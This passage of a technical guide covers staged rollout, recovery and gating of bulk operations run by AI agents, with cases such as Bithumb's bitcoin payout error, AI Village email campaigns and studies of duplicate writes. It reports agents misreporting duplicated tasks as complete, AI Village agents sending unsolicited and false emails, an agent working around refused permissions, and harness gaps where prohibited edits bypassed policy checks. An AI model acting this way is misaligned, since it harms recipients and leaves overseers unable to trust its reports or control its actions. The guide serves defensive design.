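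With card payments, a company can authorise a charge, so that the customer's bank reserves the amount, and capture (collect) it later. The company can authorise a whole stage, compare the total with its plan and release any wrong charges before collecting any money. A mistaken hold of €4,000 may still leave the customer unable to pay the rent until the bank lifts it. The method works for charges but not for refunds or prizes, which the company pays out.

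### Putting the irreversible step last

Each refund in the example takes five steps. The agent calculates the amount, corrects the invoice, books the refund in the ledger, pays it and emails the customer. The company can redo the first three steps as often as it likes, but it can't reliably undo the payment or the email.

If the agent sends the email first and each of the other four steps fails for 1 percent of customers, about 394 of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99⁴) will be told about a refund that has not arrived. Sending the email last lets the harness limit it to customers whose payment has gone through.

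The agent should also complete the reversible steps for the whole manifest before it makes the first payment. The company can then compare the total in the ledger with the total it overcharged. If it owes €120,000 and the ledger shows €12 million, the unit error is obvious and nobody has received anything. The agent then needs to run only the last two steps in stages.

The harness should be able to repeat any step after the payment safely. It can repeat the update that marks a record as paid without harm, but if it repeats the payment after a timeout, it may pay the customer twice. The next section covers this problem.

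### When staging itself does harm

Sometimes telling a few people first is worse than telling everyone at once. If a listed company emails its quarterly results to 20 shareholders and waits a day, those 20 can trade on the news at the expense of the rest, even if they were chosen at random. In the United States, Regulation FD forbids a listed company to deliberately give important information to selected investors before it tells the public. The company can instead test its email and website with invented figures, have a few insiders check the real ones, and publish everything at the same moment.

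An embargoed report cannot be tested on a live slice, because publishing even one copy ends the embargo. Giving early copies to journalists who promise to wait carries a smaller risk, but the risk grows with each copy. If each of 50 journalists has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the report, the detection formula gives a chance of about 39 percent that at least one will leak it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A dummy article can safely test the publishing software, as long as it doesn't trigger alerts to subscribers.

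Delays between stages cause harm when the message is an urgent safety warning. Suppose a pharmacy has to warn 10,000 patients about a contaminated medicine that kills one in 1,000 of its users each day. If the pharmacy warns 20, 200, 2,000 and then 7,780 patients, with a day between stages, 9,980 patients are still taking the medicine during the first day, 9,780 during the second and 7,780 during the third. That adds up to 27,540 patient-days of use and about 28 deaths.

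Ten-minute waits would reduce the expected deaths to about 0.2 and still leave enough time to notice that the telephone number in the warning is wrong. The pharmacy could also test the number on its own phones first, then warn everyone. If it has to use stages because its phone lines can't handle 10,000 calls at once, it should warn the patients in most danger first, even though the usual advice is to begin where mistakes matter least.

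### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins

On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb was paying out prizes from a promotion when an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. Winners received 2,000 bitcoins each instead of 2,000 won, or a little over a dollar, according to Digital Today (2026). No AI agent was involved, but an agent with the same permissions could easily make the same error.

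Bithumb credited a total of about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*). Some prizes must have been larger than 2,000 bitcoins, because 249 prizes of that size would total only 498,000. The credits were worth about 60 trillion won and were roughly 15 times the 42,000 or so bitcoins the exchange held.

South Korea's central bank said the wrong unit was a data entry mistake but blamed missing controls for the accident. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* summarises the bank's findings. Employees could make such payments without a supervisor's approval, and Bithumb compared its ledger with its actual holdings only once a day. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to respond. Meanwhile, recipients sold 1,788 bitcoins, and the price on the exchange fell from about 98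 million won to 81 million. Other customers lost about 1 billion won as they sold in panic, as their automatic sell orders went through, or as the exchange liquidated bitcoin that secured their loans.

Bithumb had once required several approvals. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that the company had dropped this step while upgrading its system, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the chief executive also mentioned two earlier mistaken payouts, both very small and since recovered.

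Paying one winner first would have revealed the error, because every prize had the wrong unit, but it might not have prevented the crash. One winner with 2,000 bitcoins would have held more than all the recipients together sold that evening. Stages of ten or a hundred winners would have released at least 20,000 or 200,000 bitcoins without revealing anything new. The first payment needed to go to an account that nobody would trade from. Bithumb had a test account among the recipients, and an employee discovered the error by looking at it. If the company had paid that account first and checked it before paying anyone else, no customer would have received a bitcoin.

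A limit on the money available would have stopped the payments without anyone having to notice the error. Bithumb's rival Upbit uses separate accounts for promotions and sets aside the amount in advance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *How To Prevent a 'Second Bithumb Incident'*. An account holding 620,000 won and no bitcoin could not have paid even one of the bitcoin prizes. Blocking trades of newly credited prizes for an hour would also have helped, because Bithumb needed 40 minutes to notice and respond.

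South Korea's financial regulator has since announced similar rules for all exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) requires exchanges to use software that blocks a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the plan, have another party check each entry, and get more approvals for larger sums. Exchanges must also compare their ledgers with their holdings every five minutes. That comparison would not be enough on its own, because a recipient can sell within five minutes.

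### Five hundred messages from one account

Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) was the source of reports that spread in February 2026 about an AI agent sending unwanted messages. The software engineer Chris Boyd had been using OpenClaw, the agent that later deleted Yue's emails, to prepare a daily news digest. Boyd then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. By Boyd's account, the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and Boyd's wife, and also messaged random contacts.

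Some later reports changed the story. For example, the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that all 500 messages went to random contacts. The full article, which appears in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), relies only on Boyd's account and gives neither a technical cause nor the number of contacts affected.

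Nobody had asked for a mass mailing, so there was no list of planned messages from which to send a small first batch. A cap on outgoing messages could have created the stages instead. With a cap of one, Boyd would have had to approve the second message and would at least have learned that the agent was writing to people. The first message may have looked harmless on its own, but ten in a row would have made the repetition plain. A cap of 100 would have prevented at least four-fifths of the messages, though perhaps not the ones to strangers. Restricting the agent to Boyd's own number for the first week would have protected everyone else without affecting the news digest, which needed no other recipient.

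### Acts of kindness in the AI Village

AI Village is an experiment by the non-profit Sage in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. On 22 December 2025, its ten agents were told to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the instructions and includes a summary of events written by a language model.

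The agents sent thank-you emails to programmers and teachers who had not asked for them, and counted emails sent instead of confirmations. After sending each email, they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked the Sent folder. Two agents sent 35 emails on the first day. The total was 118 after three days and 157 after four, and the summary records one confirmed positive response by then, from a chair-caning business. One agent put "no reply needed" in its subject line, which discouraged recipients from sending the confirmation it was supposed to obtain.

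On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from the experiment's logs. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a code change and typed the address, the subject and the text in separate sessions. The email was an unsent draft for almost six minutes, but nobody read it before the agent clicked "Send" and recorded the act as complete. Willison mainly objects that the organisers let agents write to strangers without human review.

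A first stage of one email would probably have revealed nothing, because most recipients never answered. Three well-known programmers, Pike, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, are on record as objecting. If about 2 percent of recipients complain, ten emails have an 18 percent chance of producing a complaint and 100 have an 87 percent chance. The agents would have learned far more from confirmations, the signal their instructions already specified. If the harness had required five confirmations from the first ten recipients before releasing the next email, the campaign would almost certainly have ended on the first day.

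Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an earlier AI Village campaign in which Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. If the agents had sent ten emails first, most would have bounced, exposing the problem at once.

The text of the emails was harder to judge from a small sample. When the agents promoted a puzzle game, most of them were accurate at first but began making false claims after about five to ten emails, such as invented testimonials from teachers. Reviewing one email per agent would have missed most of these claims, reviewing ten might have caught the first few, and reviewing a hundred would have made the problem obvious. When the agents promoted a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, one of them treated a charity's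 polite rejection as an endorsement. The others repeated the claim, and eventually an email said the charity was using the tool worldwide. A program that compared each draft with a list of approved facts could have stopped these emails from being sent.

After the complaints in December, the organisers told the agents to send no more unsolicited emails, and then extended the ban to code proposals and comments on other people's projects. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the experiment, conceded that they should probably have done so during the earlier campaign. The agents then built a web form where people could ask for help. The form would have supplied first recipients who had consented, but the organisers had not approved it by the end of the week.

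### Refunds, corrections and apologies

A compensating action offsets an earlier one without undoing it. Bithumb could reverse most of its error because the bitcoins had never left its own ledger. It took back 99.7 percent of them on the same day, according to Financial News (2026), and used its own assets to replace the 1,788 that recipients had sold. The sold bitcoins were worth between 145 and 175 billion won at that evening's prices. One report gives their value as 13 billion won, which instead matches the 125 bitcoins that Digital Today described as still unrecovered three days later.

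The company also had to compensate customers who had received no prize. It promised those who had sold in panic 110 percent of their loss, and gave 20,000 won to everyone logged in at the time. Lee puts the total at about 2.5 billion won. Getting money back from recipients took much longer. On 28 October, almost nine months after the error, Bithumb won its third lawsuit in a row against recipients, and another suit, over about 500 million won, was still open (홍, 2026, *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*). The regulator had not decided Bithumb's penalty by 30 October (윤, 2026, *빗썸, 기본법 제정 앞두고 또 사고⋯가상자산 업계 '한숨'*).

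If the billing company charges a customer twice, it can refund the money within days. But the refund doesn't cover an overdraft fee or a failed rent payment caused by the second charge unless the company asks about them. Recovering an overpayment is harder, because the recipient may have spent the money, and the company has to go to court if they won't cooperate.

Some people who read the original message won't read the correction. Suppose 10,000 customers receive an email that states the wrong refund, 60 percent open it, and 60 percent open the correction. If the two are independent, 24 percent of customers (0.6 × 0.4), or 2,400 people, read the wrong figure without seeing the correction. A correction also can't undo the disclosure when a customer's billing statement goes to a stranger. The company can ask the stranger to delete the statement, and it should tell the customer whose statement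 it was.

Sending a correction is also a bulk operation that an agent can get wrong. Its manifest should come from the log of emails actually sent, so that customers who never received the error aren't confused by a correction. The company can write and test the text before the first live stage, when nobody is in a hurry.

Whether to apologize depends even more on the recipient. Abramov complained to the AI Village agents but asked them to confirm that they had discussed it, so a reply was welcome. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop", so an apology by email would have been another unsolicited message.

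## Stopping and resuming halfway through

Staging creates a mixed state, in which some items have the change and others don't. With long bake times, this state can last for weeks. The detection formula assumes that the agent can halt safely at any point during that time. The agent can't do so if nobody can tell which items it has already changed, or if other programs malfunction when they encounter a mix of changed and unchanged items.

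### Done, untouched and unknown

Suppose the billing company's agent is sending 5,000 monthly invoices through an online invoicing service, in batches of 20. The service has confirmed 62 batches when the 63rd request times out, and the harness halts the job. The manifest now contains three groups:

| Group | Invoices | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 1,240 | The service confirmed them |
| Unknown | 20 | The harness sent the request but received no reply |
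| Untouched | 3,740 | The harness never sent them |

An agent that restarts from the top of the list without checking which invoices it has already sent will invoice 1,240 customers twice. At an average of €80 per invoice, this overbills them by about €99,000 in total. An agent that continues from the first unconfirmed invoice may send up to 20 duplicates, and one that skips the timed-out batch may leave up to 20 customers without an invoice.

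The unknown group grows with the number of workers. If ten agents send batches in parallel and someone cuts them all off, up to 200 invoices end up in that group. A planned pause can avoid this, because the harness stops handing out new batches and waits for the outstanding replies, but an emergency stop or a crash leaves no time to wait.

A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. Several things may have happened to the batch:

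| What happened | What an immediate look-up finds | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | No invoices | Send the batch again |
| The service sent all 20, but its reply got lost | 20 invoices | Mark all 20 as done |
| The service stopped after 12 | 12 invoices | Send the other 8 |
| The request is still waiting in a queue | No invoices | Wait |

A lost request and a slow one look the same to the harness. Resending the batch is right if the request was lost, but creates 20 duplicates if it was only slow. The network can also deliver one request twice, in which case the harness may receive an ordinary confirmation and have no reason to check for duplicates.

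### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a September 2026 study by Jiapeng Li of Microsoft, measured how agents handle such failures. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and a database, and made selected requests fail in twelve different ways. Nine models carried out tasks such as charging several customers for an invoice. Some also ran inside three ready-made harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. In each of the 25,930 runs, a program compared the task with a log of everything the services had done. In the main tests, the instructions ended with a request to perform every action exactly once.

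| What happened to the request | Duplicates, six leading models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| Still in progress when the agent saw a timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

When a confirmation got lost, the leading models nearly always looked up the result before trying again. This check fails when the request is still in progress, because the look-up finds nothing. Failure rates then ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings update late. They allowed for that delay but counted it from the error message, before the request had taken effect.

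Leading models duplicated 13 percent of writes when they had no way to look up the result, compared with 28 to 31 percent of similar writes when they did. The rate was lower without a lookup because the models usually asked a human operator instead. A listing that omits recent or unfinished requests can therefore be worse than no listing at all.

The agents' reports were little help in finding the duplicates. In the main test, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of those runs, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain.

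The choice of harness made little difference, but when the software automatically retried failed requests before the model saw the error, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. In six models that Li retested without the instruction to act exactly once, duplicates of requests still in progress rose from 58 to 71 percent.

These percentages describe what agents do after a failure, not how often failures occur. The tasks were also short, with about ten writes at most. A job of 5,000 invoices has many more chances for a timeout.

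### Why checking is not enough

Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one execution unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose the timed-out batch of invoices either got lost or will run later. Until the service processes it, every look-up gives the same result in both cases. If the batch got lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again, say after ten minutes. Because the agent can't tell the two cases apart, it also resends the batch when the original is merely delayed by more than ten minutes, and 20 customers receive two invoices.

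Waiting an hour before resending the batch doesn't solve the problem for delays of more than an hour. The agent could choose never to resend the batch, but then 20 customers would get no invoice if the original was lost.

Known time limits remove this difficulty. Suppose the service processes or discards every request within a time Δ, and new invoices appear in its listing within a further time λ. The agent can then wait Δ + λ after sending a request and trust the listing. If Δ is 10 minutes and λ is 2 minutes, it waits 12 minutes. However, few services publish such limits.

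### What idempotency keys change

An action is idempotent if executing it several times has the same effect as executing it once. Setting a price to €10.50 is idempotent, but raising it by 5 percent is not, because doing so twice raises it by 10.25 percent. A manifest should therefore store the intended final value, such as the new price, instead of the calculation where possible.

Sending an invoice isn't idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it safe to repeat. The harness attaches an identifier to the request, such as "november-invoices/customer-4711". The service executes the first request with that key and answers any repeat with the original result. Li also proves that keys are sufficient for the request to take effect exactly once, even if nobody knows the delay. Every copy carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, and resending the request until a confirmation arrives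 ensures that at least one does. For a batch, the service also has to resume where it stopped.

Li tested four models on services changed to accept a key on every write. Previously, only the billing service and one social network had accepted keys. The agents used the keys in 98 percent of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. It fell from 61 to 9 percent for requests still in progress and from 74 to 7 percent for requests delivered twice.

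The remaining duplicates arose because agents sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 repeats of slow requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The harness should therefore create and attach the keys itself.

Li also tested partly finished batches, in which the database had stored half of the rows before the error arrived. Without keys, agents stored some rows twice in 25 percent of these runs. The rate fell to zero when every write accepted a key, and also when these writes had no keys but the harness looked up the earlier attempt before allowing a repeat. The company can likewise look up its 20 unknown invoices before retrying them, as long as it checks each one and not just the batch.

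To see how far waiting can replace keys, Li had the harness hold back each repeat for a set time and then look up the result. The table gives the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once:

| Method | Request always takes 90 seconds | Request takes 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average length of a run with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
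| Harness waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works very well if the wait is longer than the delay, and badly otherwise. A bulk operation can wait much longer than the agents in this experiment, because the harness can set the 20 unknown invoices aside, continue with the other 3,740 and return to the 20 the next day. That would cover every delay Li tested, though a real service may release old requests days later, after an outage.

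Developers should also be careful about what safeguards they promise the model. In one test, the model was told that the harness would check before any request was repeated. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator in 3 percent of runs with slow requests, down from 12 percent, and its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent because the harness couldn't detect unfinished requests either.

### A manifest with a status for each item

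To resume a job days later, a new session needs a record of every item, which the manifest can provide if each row has a key and a status. In a job that sends invoices, the harness writes "sending" beside each invoice before it makes the request, and "done" after the confirmation arrives. If the harness crashes in between, the row is still marked "sending", and the next session treats the outcome as unknown. If the harness recorded only completed invoices, the row would look untouched and the next session would send the invoice again.

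The restart can then follow a fixed procedure:

1. Make sure that the old session has stopped, so that two agents don't work through the same list.
2. Load the saved manifest without searching for customers again.
3. Send each item marked "sending" again with its original key. If the service doesn't accept keys, wait, look the item up, and pass it to a person if its status is still unclear.
4. Compare the number of items marked "done" with the service's own count.
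5. Check whether any untouched items have changed since the halt, for example because a customer has cancelled.
6. Continue with a small stage, because the model or the service may have changed during the pause.

Running the original search again can return the wrong customers, depending on how the search was worded. A search for all customers with an unpaid balance includes the 1,240 who already have an invoice. A search for customers without a November invoice leaves them out, but it adds people who signed up during the pause and were not in the plan. If the search index updates late, this search also returns some customers whose invoices have just gone out.

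Fetching search results one page at a time causes a less obvious error. Suppose the agent asks for page 1 of the customers without an invoice, bills those 20 and asks for page 2. The first 20 customers have dropped out of the results, so the old page 2 has become page 1, and the agent skips it. If this continues, the agent misses about half the list without receiving an error message. A new search can also change the order of the items, which prevents the harness from reproducing its random shuffle. The next stage may then not be a random sample.

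The key for each item should come from the manifest and stay the same for the whole job. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns against relying only on identifiers that the model supplies. Deriving the key from the request's content doesn't always work either. If a customer owes two separate €20 charges, both requests have the same content, so the service would drop the second as a repeat.

If the harness uses one key for a whole batch, it must not regroup the invoices after a restart, because Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe and rejects a key if the request's contents have changed. The company should also find out how long the service stores its keys. A service that deletes them after a day offers no protection to an agent that resumes after a week of bake time.

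Keys prevent repeats, but they don't stop a resumed agent from making a new mistake, such as billing a customer who was never on the list. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* recommends limiting what an agent may write during recovery and comparing the result with the original task, although it tests neither measure. In the billing job, the harness can reject any invoice that isn't on the manifest or is already marked "done".

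Existing software can handle a simple pause correctly. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested two toolkits for building agents, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, with a tool that counted how often it ran. The OpenAI agent made one charge, and a new process that loaded its saved session did not repeat it. LangGraph paused an agent before the tool ran, ran the tool once after approval, and did not run it again when the researchers sent a stray second command to resume. But when they submitted a damaged save file in 40 runs, the software stored it every time without an error, and the failure appeared only at the next attempt to load it. A harness should therefore reload the manifest right after saving it, while the session that has the job's details is still open.

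### Going back or going forward

After a halt, the company can undo the finished items, complete the rest or leave the batch partly done. If the finished items are correct and the halt had an outside cause, such as a timeout, completing the rest is usually best. Cancelling 1,240 correct invoices because the next 20 are in doubt would only confuse customers. If the finished items are wrong, the company has to undo or repair them before it continues.

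The simplest way to undo the job is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the whole database from before it ran. But this also erases everything other people have entered since. If the company took a snapshot on Monday and restores it on Thursday, it loses three days of orders and address changes. A snapshot is therefore a good remedy within minutes of the job, but becomes a poor one over a week of bake time.

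Restoring individual records from the manifest avoids most of this damage. For each record, the harness compares the current address with the one it wrote:

- If they match, it puts the original back.
- If the record still contains the original, it does nothing.
- If the record contains something else, somebody has edited it since, and a person should decide.

Reversing a bulk change is itself a bulk operation and can take far longer than the original change. Atlassian needed up to 14 days to restore sites that a script had deleted in 23 minutes. A company reversing a change should restore 20 records and check them before it restores the rest.

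Some steps have no original to restore. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed a related problem in databases, where a long transaction (a group of changes that the database treats as a unit) can delay shorter ones by holding data they need. They proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database either completes every step or runs compensating transactions to amend the part that has already run.

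Each of the steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ has a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and C₃ respectively. When T₃ fails permanently, the system runs C₂ and then C₁, so it undoes the latest completed step first. For an invoice, T₁ might create the document, T₂ enter it in the ledger and T₃ send it. If the service rejects the customer's email address, C₂ reverses the ledger entry and then C₁ cancels the document.

Because other work can run between the steps, someone may act on a result before the system reverses it. A customer who sees an invoice in their online account may pay it before C₁ cancels it, and the company then owes a refund. Compensation can't withdraw what a person has already read, as the previous section described. In a bulk operation, each invoice should be its own saga, because if all 5,000 formed a single saga, a failure at the 1,241st would cancel the 1,240 before it.

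The company can also make a mixture of old and new address formats harmless, so that a halt creates no urgency. It first updates every program that reads addresses to accept both formats, as in the two-stage releases at Amazon. The agent then fills in the new fields and leaves the old address line in place. Each record includes a format number that specifies which fields to use, so programs don't have to infer the format from the contents. Once the agent has converted all the records and the bake time is over, the company deletes the old lines as a separate job.

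The job can then stop at any point and stay stopped for weeks. But programs that change an address have to update both versions. If one of them updates only the old line after a customer moves, the new fields still contain the previous address, and the next invoice goes there.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. No AI was involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a mixture of old and new software.

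To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight began installing new code on its eight order-routing servers on 27 July, a few servers a day. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.

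When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, a function that had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without testing Power Peg again, so the server kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete. It made 4 million trades covering 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders.

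The old code did no harm as long as no order carried the flag, and the new code worked as planned. The damage came when orders using the flag's new meaning reached a server that still applied the old one. The staged installation didn't reveal this because the programme that used the flag had not yet begun. Counting the updated servers before the market opened would have shown seven instead of eight. Knight's system also sent 97 emails that morning with the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

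Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it while flagged orders continued to arrive. Those servers also still had Power Peg, which the orders now activated. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses regardless of which version each server had, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

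An agent could easily cause a similar conflict by reusing a field. Suppose it puts country codes in an old field for US states, and the company updates all its programs except the one that calculates tax. That program would treat "DE", the code for Germany, as Delaware. A new field with a new name would avoid this, because the tax program would not read it.

### Transactional tools for agents

Researchers have begun to build software that manages such recoveries for agents, but it is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

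*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of cooperating agents. The software keeps a record outside the models' contexts of completed steps, the dependencies between them and the compensating actions, and separate agents check each result. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding, with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 for comparison.

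One of Chang and Geng's results bears directly on resuming a job. In their wedding problem, a driver called Pat had reached the airport by 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1 then wrote a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, discarding a step that was already complete. The same mistake can make a resumed agent send an invoice twice. But the test covered only plans, with no real bookings or payments for the software to cancel. They also present individual schedules instead of success rates over many runs, and the models are now old.

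According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), SagaLLM also can't recover agents that run fixed code, or that combine code with instructions to a model. Many bulk operations work this way, with a script for the ordinary records and a model for the odd ones.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real operations. The system sits between the agent and its tools. It carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole task is ready, and meanwhile the agent receives a note that the email is queued.

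In a test of Atomix, an agent attempted 30 customer-service tasks with 30 percent of its tool calls forced to fail. With Atomix, 57 percent of tasks succeeded without leaving errors behind, compared with 0 to 7 percent for six other methods. Restoring a saved checkpoint and repeating the later steps achieved 53 percent, one task fewer than Atomix.

Atomix's advantage over checkpoints was clearer with emails. In 500 trials in which the task failed and no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none. Repeating steps from a checkpoint sent 200, and compensation alone sent 400, because a sent email can't be undone. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more programming for each tool. With the email tool deliberately mislabelled as reversible, Atomix sent 300, so its protection depends on someone classifying every tool correctly.

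These experiments provide less evidence about jobs that crash and resume. Atomix is a single-process prototype, and Mohammadi and colleagues used only small code checks to test whether it prevents duplicates after a crash. If a task contains several emails, Atomix sends them one after another, so a failure after the first leaves the rest unsent. The researchers concede that no software above the tools can prevent this. The harness would still need a manifest that records each email's status.

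*Cordon* (2026) similarly holds external effects until a task passes its checks, and *Agentic Transaction* (2026) requires a system to roll back or compensate for any task that doesn't meet its conditions. These designs work well for a single invoice, which the harness can create and check before sending. They can't replace staged execution, because nobody can see how customers respond to an invoice until some have received it.

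## Where the pause between stages is enforced

After the billing company's agent converts its first 20 addresses, it can still access the other 9,980, and neither the script nor the database makes it stop. The company can put the rule "stop after 20 and wait" in four places: the agent's instructions, the harness, the customer database, or a separate person or program that releases each stage.

| Place for the rule | Cost | Typical failure | After a lost instruction | After a restart | With a second agent |
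|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One sentence | The agent overlooks it | Fails | Works if the new session receives it | Works if the second agent receives it |
| Harness | Programming, and tests after each change of settings | The agent finds a route that the harness doesn't guard | Works | Works if the stage is saved on disk | Works if both agents share one record |
| Database or other service | Changes to the service itself | One command changes many records but counts as one | Works | Works | Works if the limit covers the whole job |
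| Separate releaser | Waiting time and someone's attention | The releaser approves without looking | Works if something blocks unreleased stages | Works if the release is saved | Works if both agents need the same release |

An instruction to pause works only while it is in the agent's context. Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait when the harness summarised the conversation. In one set of conversations tested by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept about 90 percent of users' rules when the conversations were 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as they grew longer. The instruction is still worth writing, because an agent that doesn't know about the pause may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, quotes one who refused several requests and saw the agent continue another way.

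The harness can block the 21st write whether or not the agent remembers to stop, but only if the write goes through a path the harness controls. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that limits on file access apply only within the tool that implements them, so a shell command can still reach the same files. Similarly, an agent blocked from using the address tool could write to the database from a script, unless the harness withholds the database password from the agent.

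A settings change can also let an action bypass a check. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested released harnesses with add-ons from independent developers. In one harness, a policy add-on compared each edit with a list of prohibitions, and an approval add-on asked the operator to approve it. The harness called the add-ons in the order in which they had registered and stopped at the first answer. When the researchers switched the policy add-on from observing to enforcing, it registered again and moved behind the approval add-on. The operator then approved a prohibited edit, which went through without a policy check. In another harness, a saved rule allowing edits had the same effect, because the policy reviewer looked only at requests that still needed approval. A company should therefore test the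 gate after every settings change, for example by requesting an unreleased write to a test record.

A restart can erase the pause between stages. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers, which are packages that the hosting software routinely stops and replaces. Of the 265 systems that have to keep conversations, paused runs or memories between requests, 37 percent lose them when the program restarts. If the stage number is lost too, the agent may start again with another first batch of 20, or with no limit at all. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an industrial system that stores each request in a database, so a request waiting for human approval survives a restart. The harness should also keep its record in a database, and stop if that record is missing.

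Two agents on the same job can each convert a first 20 unless they share a count. They can also overwrite each other's work. A lease prevents this by giving one agent the sole right to make changes for a limited time. In *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, an agent has to renew its lease before it expires, so a crashed agent doesn't block the instrument forever. But a slow agent may resume after its lease has expired and another agent has taken over. Each lease should therefore have a higher number than the last, and the database should reject writes with an old number.

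A limit in the database applies to scripts, restarts and second agents. It has to count changed records instead of requests, because a single request can change all 10,000. The company can add this limit to its own database, but it can't make an outside mail or payment provider add one.

A separate releaser decides when the next stage may start, but can't enforce that decision alone. If the agent already has the password, it can start the stage even after an employee tells it to "wait until Tuesday". Each release should name the exact manifest, script and stage, and work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) points out that an approval can go stale, for example if a company blocklists a vendor after someone has approved a change to the vendor's record. The most reliable arrangement is for the releaser to decide, the harness or database to enforce the decision, and the instruction to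 tell the agent why it has to stop.

### A staged executor

The following procedure combines these parts. The word at the start of each line shows who performs the step.

```
AGENT     propose the manifest, the script and any difficult records
HARNESS   dry-run the script on the whole manifest
RELEASER  approve the plan, check, stage sizes and waits; release stage 1
HARNESS   freeze all of these and save their checksums
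HARNESS   generate a seed and shuffle the manifest with it

for each stage (20, 200, 2,000, the rest):
  HARNESS   stop unless this stage has a release for these checksums
  HARNESS   take the lease and the next items in the shuffled order
  HARNESS   save a snapshot of each item; set aside any edited since the freeze
  HARNESS   for each item: mark "sending", run the script with its key,
            mark "done" once the service confirms
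  CHECKER   check every item changed so far
  HARNESS   if the check passed, wait for the set time and activity
  CHECKER   check every item again
  RELEASER  choose one:
              promote: release the next stage (only if both checks passed)
              hold:    change nothing until a later decision
              undo:    have the harness restore the items named
```

The agent's work ends before the first write. If the job needs a separate judgment for each address, the harness gets the new value from the agent and writes it itself. The agent may halt the job at any time and suggest a correction after a failure. It should not draw the sample, edit the frozen files or the check, shorten a wait or issue a release. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also advises keeping passwords and general command-line access out of the model's context.

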